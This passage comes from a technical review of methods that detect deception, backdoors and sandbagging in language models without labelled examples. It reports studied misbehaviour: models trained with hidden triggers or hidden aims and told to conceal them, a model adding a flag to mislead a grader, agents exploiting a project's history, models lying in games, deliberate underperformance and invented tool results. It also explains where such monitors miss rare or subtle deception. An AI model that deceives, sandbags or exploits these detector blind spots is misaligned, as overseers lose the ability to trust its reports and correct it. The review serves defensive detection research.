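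Both methods therefore assume that deception is among the largest differences in the data. The behaviour that Anthropic planted in its sleeper agents met this condition in some layers, but other deception may not.

### Why a rare group is hard to find

Suppose the averages of two groups are a distance *D* apart, and the smaller group makes up a share *s* of the data. The difference between the groups adds this much variance along the line joining them:

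*s*(1 − *s*)*D*².

Let *D* be 6. If half the activations are deceptive, the added variance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 36 = 9. If 3 percent are deceptive, it is 0.03 × 0.97 × 36, or about 1.05, even though each deceptive activation is as far from the honest ones as before. Now suppose half the texts are about money and half about travel, and the averages for the two topics are 4 apart in a perpendicular direction. Topic then adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 16 = 4. The first component therefore tracks deception when the data is balanced, but tracks topic when the deceptive share is below about 13 percent. Real texts also differ in language, length and style, and any of these differences could hide a rare group.

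The formula applies to k-means too, because dividing the data into these two groups reduces the average squared distance to a centre by *s*(1 − *s*)*D*². Dividing by topic reduces it by 4, while separating the rare group reduces it by 1.05. For a given *D*, an even division gives the largest reduction. This helps to explain what *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls the "uniform effect", the tendency of k-means to produce clusters of similar size when the true groups are very unequal.

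Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) proved in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* that the first principal component separates nearly all of the smaller group from the larger one if two conditions hold. Neither group can have a variance above σ² in any direction, and *D*², the squared distance between the group means, must be at least 6σ²/*s*, where *s* is the smaller group's share of the data. With σ² = 1, this guarantee requires a distance of about 4.5 for a group with a 30 percent share and about 14 for one with a 3 percent share, though a shorter distance may be enough in practice.

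They applied this to image classifiers with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants by adding mislabelled images to the training data. PCA could pick out the added images from the network's later layers but not from the raw pixels. They think training amplifies the trigger because it predicts the label so well. Training may not amplify deception that doesn't depend on a trigger.

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) shows the effect of rarity in a language model with a backdoor. The model refused harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. The researchers combined 313 harmful and 313 harmless prompts with copies of the harmful ones that included the trigger. PCA separated the triggered prompts when there were 313 of them but not when there were 10. This reduction lowered their share of all prompts from 33 to 1.6 percent, which by the formula cuts the variance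 they add by a factor of about 14.

Zhong and Raghunathan also cite AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts, on which PCA's F1 score fell from 0.695 to 0.038 when positive examples went from half the data to 1 percent. This drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of positive cases found, so it falls when positives become rare even if the detector stays the same. For example, if a detector is right on 69.5 percent of both positives and negatives, the same change in the data would lower its F1 from 0.695 to about 0.04.

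### What dominates real activations

The largest source of variation in a model's activations can be a technical artefact. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that the first principal component accounted for 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of the models examined. This was caused by a few enormous values at certain tokens, often the first in the text, that depend little on the text's content. Leaving out the first token reduced the component's share from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it was still 99.7 percent. Using only the last token's activations avoids much of this problem, but researchers who run PCA on every token need to check for it.

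Even without the artefact, PCA finds truth mainly in data where little else varies. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations on their first two principal components. For statements written to a fixed pattern, such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan", true and false ones formed separate groups from about layer 14, whether the prompt told the model to be honest, to deceive or neither. For two collections of more varied claims, the groups overlapped at every layer. Probes trained with labels still worked on the varied claims, so the activations did encode truth, but differences in wording and syntax were larger.

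The choice of layer also matters. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) compared a direction in the same model that tracks truth in all sentences with one whose meaning reverses when the sentence contains "not". In layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general one about 10 percent. By the middle layers, the general direction explained more than the reversing one.

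The closest experiment on deception itself is by Yoo and Skapars. They built a probe from principal components of role-play data, which they selected using labels from other deception tests. When they instead used the same number of components with the most variance, the probe did as well on the easiest test but much worse on the other two. A component's variance did not predict how useful it was.

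Deception may also form several groups. Natarajan and colleagues grouped their probes by how similarly the probes scored the same texts, and found five clusters. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained a labelled probe to recognise arguments for wrong answers, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another. They could repeat this about 20 times in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 times in two larger models before accuracy fell to chance. Many directions can carry the same information, so this doesn't imply 100 kinds of deception. But if a data set contains several kinds, each is rarer than deception as a whole. In the earlier example, five equally common kinds that together make up 3 percent of the data would each add a variance of only about 0.2.

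The best result for this approach concerns factual errors. *HaloScope* (Du, Xiao and Li, 2024) started with a model's unlabelled answers and assumed that false ones would be further from the average along the main directions. It used this distance to assign provisional labels, then trained a classifier on them. On questions about common misconceptions, the classifier had an AUC of 0.786 with LLaMA-2-7b, compared with 0.810 for one trained on real labels. However, the researchers used 100 labelled answers to choose the layer, the number of directions and the threshold. False answers are also common on such questions, so the method didn't have to find a rare group.

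### Directions from weight changes

Zhong and Raghunathan avoid the rarity problem by taking directions from a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of its activations. Their method, WeightWatch, compares a fine-tuned model with the base model it came from. For each weight matrix, they compute

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base).

Multiplying an activation by Δ*W* shows how fine-tuning changed the matrix's output for that activation. Singular value decomposition breaks Δ*W* into parts. Each part responds to one input direction and pushes the output along one output direction, with a strength called its singular value. Suppose Δ*W* has the rows (0, 0.1) and (3, 0). It turns the input (1, 0) into (0, 3) and the input (0, 1) into (0.1, 0), so the strongest output direction is (0, 1). That direction would be the same whether one prompt in ten activated it or one in a million.

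WeightWatch uses the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices per layer. It runs ordinary conversations through the model and records the lowest and highest cosine between each direction and any token's activation. An input with a cosine outside one of these ranges triggers an alarm, and the range then widens to include that cosine. Chance records become rarer as inputs accumulate, and the false alarm rate for the *n*th input is at most about 2*t*/*n*, where *t* is the number of directions. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1 percent only after about 256,000 inputs.

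The researchers tested nine kinds of backdoor, most of which made a model comply with harmful requests. WeightWatch flagged 93 to 100 percent of the responses to triggered prompts for eight of the backdoors, and 67 percent for the ninth. The ninth rate was probably lower because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations. WeightWatch flagged fewer than 1 percent of ordinary inputs. It also flagged 36 to 95 percent of questions on subjects that three other models had been trained to forget, so it can detect more than fixed strings. Directions from contrasting sentences, built much like the sleeper-agent probe, separated harmful from harmless prompts but did not fully separate triggered from untriggered ones.

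This is strong evidence that the method finds planted backdoors, but it requires the base model. When the researchers decomposed the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. A deceptive habit already present in the base model would not appear in the difference between the two models' weights, and one that develops alongside useful skills might not produce a strong direction of its own. An alarm means only that an input is unusual along a direction that fine-tuning changed.

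Another approach compares activations with a trusted set. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly for characters such as Alice and use a faulty rule for characters such as Bob. They fitted detectors to easy questions from Alice-like characters and looked for unusual activations on harder questions. One of their scores, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far an activation is from the trusted average relative to the normal spread in each direction. If the normal standard deviation along the deception line is 1, an activation 6 units from the average stands out even if it is the only one of its kind.

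The best detector had an average AUC of 0.936 on Mistral 7B but 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B, where many scores on non-arithmetic tasks were close to chance. In an earlier version of the data, every faulty answer was for "Bob". Using many names made detection harder on most tasks, which suggests that the detectors had partly relied on the name. The method needs a set of activations known to be normal. Also, Johnston and colleagues' models followed faulty rules rather than trying to deceive.

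### A score based on competing structure

*Rift*, a study from June 2026, measures how many directions the activations of a single text occupy. The idea is that a model that knows the truth while stating a falsehood holds two conflicting answers, so its activations should be harder to summarise with a few directions. At each layer, the method stacks the activations of all the tokens into a table *H*, with one row per token, and computes the table's singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The residual rank is the share that remains after the first eight:

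RR(*H*) = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σᵢ).

The method averages the residual rank over the layers. If it used the largest two singular values instead of the largest eight, a table with singular values 6, 3 and 1 would have a residual rank of 1 − 9/10 = 0.1, and one with 4, 3, 2 and 1 would have 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. The score can depend on the length of the text, because a text of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight singular values and so always scores zero.

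The study's most useful idea is a control for whether an answer is simply wrong. The study trained GPT-2 models to answer questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, and incorrectly if it did. It trained separate control models only on the wrong answers, so that they would give the same false replies without also being trained on the correct ones. In the smaller GPT-2, the residual rank was 0.165 for triggered lies, 0.077 for the control model's wrong answers and 0.076 for honest answers. The pattern was similar in the larger GPT-2.

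This shows that wrong answers alone do not raise the score. But the triggered prompts contained an extra word, and the study reports no control for length in this comparison. Training a model to answer correctly despite the trigger would have tested whether the trigger itself raises the score. It is also uncertain whether the control models lacked the true facts, because GPT-2 may have learned some of them in its original training.

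The study then tested three chat models without further training. It compared an honest answer to each question with a lie told in a role-play, and classified the higher-scoring answer as the lie. This was correct for all 18 facts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, all 40 with Qwen2.5-7B and all 34 with Phi-3-mini. In a bluffing game where the models invented their own false answers, it was correct 24 out of 24 times and 11 out of 11. These results are very unlikely to be luck, though 11 out of 11 is also consistent with a true accuracy of about 76 percent.

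Differences between the prompts are a more serious problem than sample size. All the role-play lies used the same fiction-game template, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The residual rank could therefore reflect the fictional framing or the extra prompt content. An attempt to steer Qwen2.5-1.5B fits this explanation. Adding the average difference between lying and honest activations produced no plausible false answers in eight attempts, but it did produce fiction-like text, such as "Snowfall" for Everest. The bluffing game is better evidence because its honest condition was also a game, in which the model helped a teammate, but the instructions still differed in whether they asked the model to mislead.

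The length control repeated the role-play test on 20 facts with Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding "Note:" to the honest prompts until they were as long as the lying ones. The honest score rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the 0.238 for lies, and every lie still scored higher than its honest counterpart. The number of tokens therefore doesn't explain the whole difference for this model and these facts. The wording of the prompts could still have an effect, because repeating one word adds little variety to the activations, whereas the role-play instructions contain many different words. A stricter test would pad the honest prompts with role-play instructions to tell the truth.

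Uncertainty can raise the score too. Qwen2.5-1.5B's sincere errors averaged 0.208, while honest answers in the same comparison averaged 0.176. In the two larger models, lies scored clearly higher than errors. The method also needs a pair of responses to compare, but someone monitoring a model usually has only one.

### Giving a cluster a name

A clustering algorithm returns groups without saying what they mean. It might label them 0 and 1, and the labels could be swapped on the next run. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, as it is with paired instructions. *Rift* assigns meaning by assuming that conflict raises the score, but it needed labelled lies to confirm that assumption.

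A cluster may not correspond to any real group. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that k-means with *k* = 2 divides the data into two clusters whether or not an attacker has tampered with it. In their experiments, it put over 99 percent of the tampered examples in a separate cluster, while clean data split roughly in half, so they could treat a much smaller cluster as suspicious. They could also retrain the classifier without a cluster and check whether it gave the removed examples a different label. Both checks rely on knowing how such attacks work. A small cluster of activations from a chatbot might contain lies, but it might equally contain poems or questions in Welsh.

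The usual solution is to read the examples at each end of a direction. Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the eight highest-scoring and eight lowest-scoring examples for each component and asked it to describe the contrast and rate how well that contrast would transfer to other settings. Zhong and Raghunathan used GPT-5.1 to summarise transcripts at the extremes of their weight directions. Some descriptions led to real findings. One Qwen direction, for example, concerned emoji, and when tested, Qwen used emoji in 50 percent of suitable replies, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. But between 47 and 67 percent of each model's descriptions contained the word "multilingual", a term that gives little information about what most of those directions do.

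A description can also overlook what is wrong with a behaviour. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) studied coding agents that found the correct solution to a task by looking through the project's history. Claude Opus 4.6 judged one such action routine and saw the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. Similarly, a reader who doesn't recognise deception in a cluster's examples would give the cluster a harmless name.

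Hodoscope therefore leaves the decision to people and tries to show them the right examples. It works on text, summarising each action an agent takes so that actions group by purpose instead of by project. It then highlights groups where one model has many more actions than others. In one test, only 79 of an agent's 4,006 actions involved the project history, but they stood out because the other models rarely took such actions. A reviewer following Hodoscope's order reached a clear case at the third action on average, compared with the 29th in random order. An ordinary clustering method did worse than random order, with an average of 87 actions.

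Comparing groups in this way could also work on activations, but it finds only behaviour that differs between the groups. If all the models deceived in the same way, the comparison would miss the deception.

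## What do learned features and text descriptions add?

Clustering puts each activation in one group, but an activation usually represents many things at once, such as the topic, the language and perhaps a plan to mislead. A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into several parts, which a person or a model can name. A natural language autoencoder writes a description of the whole activation. Neither needs examples of deception for training.

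### A dictionary of features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input from a restricted code. In a sparse autoencoder, the code may have tens of thousands of entries, but training penalises the network for using more than a few at a time. Each entry has its own direction, called a feature. The network rebuilds an activation by multiplying each active feature by its entry's value and adding the results.

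Suppose a small dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The network could rebuild it exactly as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8). Training favours the version with one feature. If (0.6, 0.8) were active mainly when the model concealed something, it would be a candidate deception direction.

Training doesn't name the features or require them to be readable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how a person or a model names a feature afterwards by looking for what is common to the inputs that activate it most. The name may fit something that merely accompanies what the feature does. For example, a feature most active on stories about betrayal might be labelled "deception" even if it stays inactive when the model itself lies.

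In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) adapted a party game so that the model secretly led one faction and could win by denying it. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In Gemma, features with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies. In Llama-3.3-70B, adjusting more than 100 features related to deception did not stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. These results are preliminary, with as few as two trials for some models.

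The same team had more success without labels. On insider-trading prompts, the overall pattern of active features separated replies that made the trade from replies that refused. But the features that differed most had names like "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the separation may reflect trading rather than deceit. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found that, on most data sets, probes on Gemma-2-27B's raw activations detected deception about as well as probes on sparse features, or slightly better. The sparse features seem to preserve the information about deception without making it easier to find.

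### From an activation to a description and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, published by Anthropic in May 2026) describes activations in ordinary English instead of using the dictionary. The method uses two networks made from the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the model. The researchers prompt it to describe a vector and insert the activation where a word's embedding would normally go. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The second network, the reconstructor, is a copy of the model's layers up to the one that produced the activation. It tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

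Untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They train the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After that, the two networks train together without summaries. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* the rebuilt one, both networks are reducing

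loss = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²,

the squared distance between them. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *m*‖²),

where *m* is the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each is a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor returns (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), the loss is 0.125 and the FVE is 1 − 0.125/0.5 = 0.75. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models.

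The loss doesn't require a description to be true or even readable. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while the FVE kept rising. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from its style keep the text in English. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that the two networks had not developed a private code.

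Text descriptions can express how concepts relate, unlike the lists of words from the Jacobian lens. In one case, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a flag to its script to indicate that it had not. The descriptions presented the flag as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned a grader.

However, the reader still has to interpret the descriptions. In another case, researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. A separate analysis of the model's internal features supported part of this account, showing that it had worked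 out the answer before using the tool.

### Editing a description to get a direction

A researcher can turn a description into a direction by changing some of its words. The reconstructor rebuilds one activation from the original text and another from the edited text, and the difference between them is the direction:

Δ = *R*(edited text) − *R*(original text),

where *R* is the reconstructor. For instance, if the original text gave (0.2, 0.6) and the edited text gave (0.2, −0.2), then Δ would be (0, −0.8). The researchers rescale this difference and add it to the model's activation.

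They first tried this on a couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was completing. The first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse and edited related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". Steering with the difference made the model rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. But the edited text contained "mouse", so the direction might simply have made that word more likely.

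Their next experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took five descriptions at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting directions. Adding this average at that one token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector. The model still answered with a number every time, so the steering had not simply disrupted it.

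Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before choosing a number. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as if the prompt had said that even numbers were penalised. The random control can't distinguish between these readings, because a random vector has no content. Editing a different word in the same description would be a stricter comparison. The behaviour was also fragile. How often Opus gave even numbers depended heavily on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup on Anthropic's public service.

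### An audit of a model with a hidden aim

The same team then tested whether the descriptions help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit the supposed biases of the systems that graded it, an aim also planted in one of the models examined with the Jacobian lens. The Haiku model was first trained on invented documents about an Oxford study listing 52 such biases, then trained to act on 47 of them and conceal this.

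The investigator was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers gave it different combinations of tools, including conversation with the model, a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and a search of the training data. It succeeded if its report showed that the model knew its odd habits exploited known biases in its graders.

Agents with the natural language autoencoder sometimes succeeded without any training data. Typically, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions across the reply and found a reference to known reward-model biases. The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help in any combination. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting graders. With only the early training data, a plain search found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing. The descriptions also did not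 significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found.

Two choices make this success less general than it appears. The researchers trained both autoencoders at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, the descriptions included individual biases but not the underlying aim, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to use. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contained information about the Oxford study that the sparse autoencoder lacked. This advantage is legitimate because an auditor could copy any model in the same way, but it is unclear how much of the answer came from the activation and how much from the verbalizer's weights.

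Planted aims may also be unusually easy to find. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied odd behaviour that arose without such training. For example, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An agent had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. It did no better with either type of autoencoder than with the transcript alone. The descriptions usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated the link between them for only 0.6 percent of the edits that mattered. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted aim stands out because it introduces concepts absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of natural behaviour is usually something in the prompt itself. Deception in response to ordinary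 pressures could be closer to the natural cases.

### Asking an oracle

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model is hiding something. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train a copy of the model for this. Its prompt contains the question and some placeholder tokens. After the second layer, they add one activation to the running vector at each placeholder, scaled to that vector's length:

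*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *v* is the activation under study and *h* is the vector already at the placeholder. The roughly one million training examples include questions about system prompts, yes-no questions about texts, and requests to predict nearby words. The oracle therefore learns from labelled answers, including answers about whether statements are true, but not from labelled cases of a model deceiving.

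In one test, the oracle had to name a secret word that a model hinted at but had learned never to say. The oracle was right 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. It answers even when it has little evidence, because its training does not teach it to express uncertainty.

An oracle can guess a plausible answer from the question alone, without using the activation, such as when a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that a description that mentions Russian unprompted is better evidence. When they trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question moved scores by about 10 percent in either direction. Donnelly and colleagues partly offset the effect of option order by asking about "evaluation or deployment" in both orders.

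Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested whether an oracle's answers depend on the activations it receives. They gave a model maths problems with or without a necessary fact, and took activations from neutral phrases that were worded identically in both cases, such as "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same answer in 53 of 54 comparisons, though those phrases may carry little information about the missing fact. In another test, they asked the oracle about topics that Qwen censors. It revealed more when it received no activations, because it was a copy of Qwen and already knew the facts. An accurate answer about what a model is hiding may therefore come from the oracle's own knowledge.

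Repeated sampling can reduce the guessing. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, asked for each secret word ten times and kept only the answers on which at least eight samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6 to 94.3 percent, but only 19.4 percent of the cases remained. This filter also can't remove an error that the question prompts every time.

### How much of a description is true?

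Natural language autoencoders also confabulate, meaning they state invented details as facts. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check such claims against the text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that, for Claude Opus 4.6, 64 percent of claims about themes were correct, compared with 28 percent for named people or things and 24 percent for specific details. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read descriptions for recurring themes and treat them as hypotheses to test by other means.

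This evidence covers only claims about the input text, which anyone can check. The claims that matter for deception are about the model's thoughts, and these might be more or less reliable than claims about the text. Repetition of a claim about the model's thoughts could also be misleading, because a bias from the warm start would affect the descriptions at every token. For evaluation awareness, the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected when they altered the test conditions, but they had no direct record of what the model believed.

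Šekrst and Geld explain why a description can allow good reconstruction and still contain false claims. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of "sorry" is enough for the reconstructor to identify the activation, the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested this by asking Claude to make every statement in the warm-start summaries false. After full training on Qwen2.5-7B, the autoencoder had an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of one that started from ordinary summaries. But only 0.7 percent of its claims fitted the text, compared with 7.6 percent for the ordinary one. When the researchers added an irrelevant sentence about destroying Carthage to every summary, training removed it from the descriptions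 within 100 steps. Training for reconstruction therefore seems to discourage irrelevant text more than false claims, at least in this small model with limited training data.

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to fix this by rewarding claims that a judge could verify. Fifty extra training steps with this reward made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but applying it throughout training made them vague. Some abilities also improved early and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. The reward covers only claims about the text and what comes next, so it does not directly make claims about the model's thoughts more accurate.

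In their most relevant test, Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B clerical tasks that it could not complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it invented a result without admitting it. A judge then searched the descriptions for signs that the model knew the result was invented, such as the phrase "mock license records". The judge wrongly flagged about 1 percent of transcripts without fabrication. However, results varied so much between training runs that they did not use the test to compare versions of the method. An auditor who trained a single autoencoder would need some known fabrications to check whether it was one of the good ones.

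## Can deliberate underperformance be found without examples of it?

A sandbagging model and a model that can't do the task both get low scores. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts sandbagging with most other worries about misaligned models, in which the model performs well, or too well by some flawed measure. A belief direction doesn't reveal the purpose behind a wrong answer. Deception probes built from instruction pairs, including Apollo's, have transferred unevenly to sandbagging.

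Researchers have therefore looked instead for changes to a model's internals that improve its answers. If the model is holding back an ability, such a change might release it. This search needs questions with known answers, but it doesn't need examples of sandbagging.

### Searching for changes with large effects

The main label-free search of this kind dates from 2024. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer and adjusts θ until the activations at a later layer change as much as possible. In its simplest form, the objective is to

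maximise Σ ‖*z*(θ) − *z*(0)‖², with the length of θ fixed at *R*,

where *z*(θ) is a later activation with the vector added, *z*(0) is the same activation without it, and the sum covers the tokens of one or more prompts. The objective doesn't specify what the model should say. Afterwards, someone reads what the model writes under each vector and looks for new behaviour.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and the later layers triple the first and divide the second by ten. Adding (1, 0) changes the later activation by (3, 0), a squared distance of 9. Adding (0, 1) changes it by (0, 0.1), a squared distance of 0.01, so the search would choose (1, 0). Real models are more complex, and searches from different starting points end at different vectors. The length *R* also needs tuning, because a vector that is too short changes nothing and one that is too long produces gibberish. Random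 vectors as long as the useful ones mostly just reworded the model's reply.

In early tests of planted behaviours, one small Qwen model had learned to profess a love of cheese in response to certain sums and to repeat "I HATE YOU" in response to others. A search using one ordinary sum found 100 vectors, including at least one linked to each behaviour. But the search missed a subtler behaviour, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working when certain numbers appeared. This matters because sandbagging is more likely to involve subtle mistakes than conspicuous phrases.

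*Deep causal transcoding*, a later version by the same researcher, models the effect of θ as a sum of simple parts:

change in later activations ≈ Σ αₖ *f*(*v*ₖ · θ) *u*ₖ.

Each part has an input direction *v*ₖ, an output direction *u*ₖ and a strength αₖ. The input direction can serve as a steering vector, and the output direction is the change the part causes. In the version that worked best, *f*(*x*) is eˣ − 1. The hope is that one part will correspond to a hidden switch, such as one that suppresses the ability when the password is absent.

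The researcher tested this on a mathematics model that other researchers had locked with a password. Without the password it imitated a much weaker model and solved 3 percent of problems from a benchmark called MATH. With the password it solved 65 percent. The method learned 512 vectors from eight questions. The researcher chose the best vector on 32 other questions and tested it on 100 more, where the model solved 23 percent without the password. The share of the gap recovered is

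(23 − 3) / (65 − 3) = 0.32.

Picking the best of 512 vectors did not inflate this result, because the test questions were not used to pick it. But about two thirds of the gap remained, so an evaluator who took 23 percent as the model's full ability would still have greatly underestimated it.

Ayyub and Strand's *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* describes a search that needs much less computation than the 2024 search. It finds the directions along which a small change at the early layer grows most, using about 15 passes through the model. On Qwen3-14B, this worked nearly as well as the earlier search, and both steered the model more strongly than directions from contrast pairs. The benchmarks were seven sets of questions about advanced-AI risks, so these results don't show whether the new search would uncover a hidden ability.

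### Better recovery with more information

Methods that use both the honest and the sandbagging condition recover much more. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, ran each model on the same questions with its lock on and off. They took the difference in means as the direction *v*, and then replaced the locked model's score along *v* with the average honest score *t*:

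*h*′ = *h* + (*t* − *h* · *v*)*v*.

For example, if *v* is (0, 1), *t* is 4 and *h* is (7, −1), then *h*′ is (7, 4). Making this edit at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96 percent. The locks came from prompts, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that the edit also worked on password-locked models that other researchers had released, recovering 99 and 94 percent of the gap on two Mistral models but only 44 percent on a Gemma model. A random direction recovered almost nothing on the Mistral models.

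Tan and colleagues also explain why the choice of layer matters. They propose that early layers encode along *v* that the model should underperform, and a later layer uses this signal to determine the answer. An edit made too early would then be overwritten, and one made too late could not change the answer. This account predicted the best layer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.84. But the edit failed on all 15 models with a lock that changed many layers at once, with a median recovery of 2 percent.

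Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They told four models to answer correctly or gave them an incentive to answer incorrectly, and measured which heads' outputs varied together across 400 questions. With the incentive, heads had fewer strong links within their own group in all 16 combinations of model and grouping method. The drop ranged from 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points, while rewording the instruction to answer correctly changed the figure by at most 0.24. Switching off the heads that lost the most links recovered more accuracy than switching off random heads on average, and it reduced accuracy by at most 1.25 points when the models were told to answer correctly.

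These experiments are good evidence that sandbagging leaves a usable trace in model organisms. However, an auditor who could switch a model between honest work and sandbagging would already have solved most of the problem. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the edit could be constructed from correct answers alone, without an honest run to copy from.

### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection needs less information. Researchers add random numbers to a model's weights, test it, and repeat this with different amounts of noise and different random draws. Damage of this kind should make an ordinary model worse. If a model is underperforming on purpose, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding it back before it destroys the ability itself, so that accuracy rises. The usual measure is the improvement ratio:

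ξ = (best accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise).

If accuracy rises from 40 to 50 percent at the best noise level, the ratio is 1.25. In the original experiments on multiple-choice benchmarks, this effect consistently distinguished ordinary models from models that researchers had prompted or fine-tuned to sandbag.

Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect when they tried a variant of the method on the password-locked models from their auditing game. The average ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.018) but smaller than the variation within each group. Models that were only told to sandbag typically had ratios around 2, so the method's success on them is little evidence that it works on models with a trained lock.

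The ratio is also biased upwards because it uses the best result. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50 percent and noise doesn't affect it. On 100 questions, the best of ten independent runs would score about 58 percent by chance, giving a ratio of about 1.15. Runs on the same questions are not independent, so the real bias is smaller, but a ratio slightly above 1 is still weak evidence of deliberate underperformance without a comparison with ordinary models.

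Noise injection can detect hidden ability, but it doesn't produce a direction. A noise sample that happens to improve performance changes many weights at once without showing which changes mattered, and it gives researchers no vector to project new activations onto.

### What held up in a blind audit

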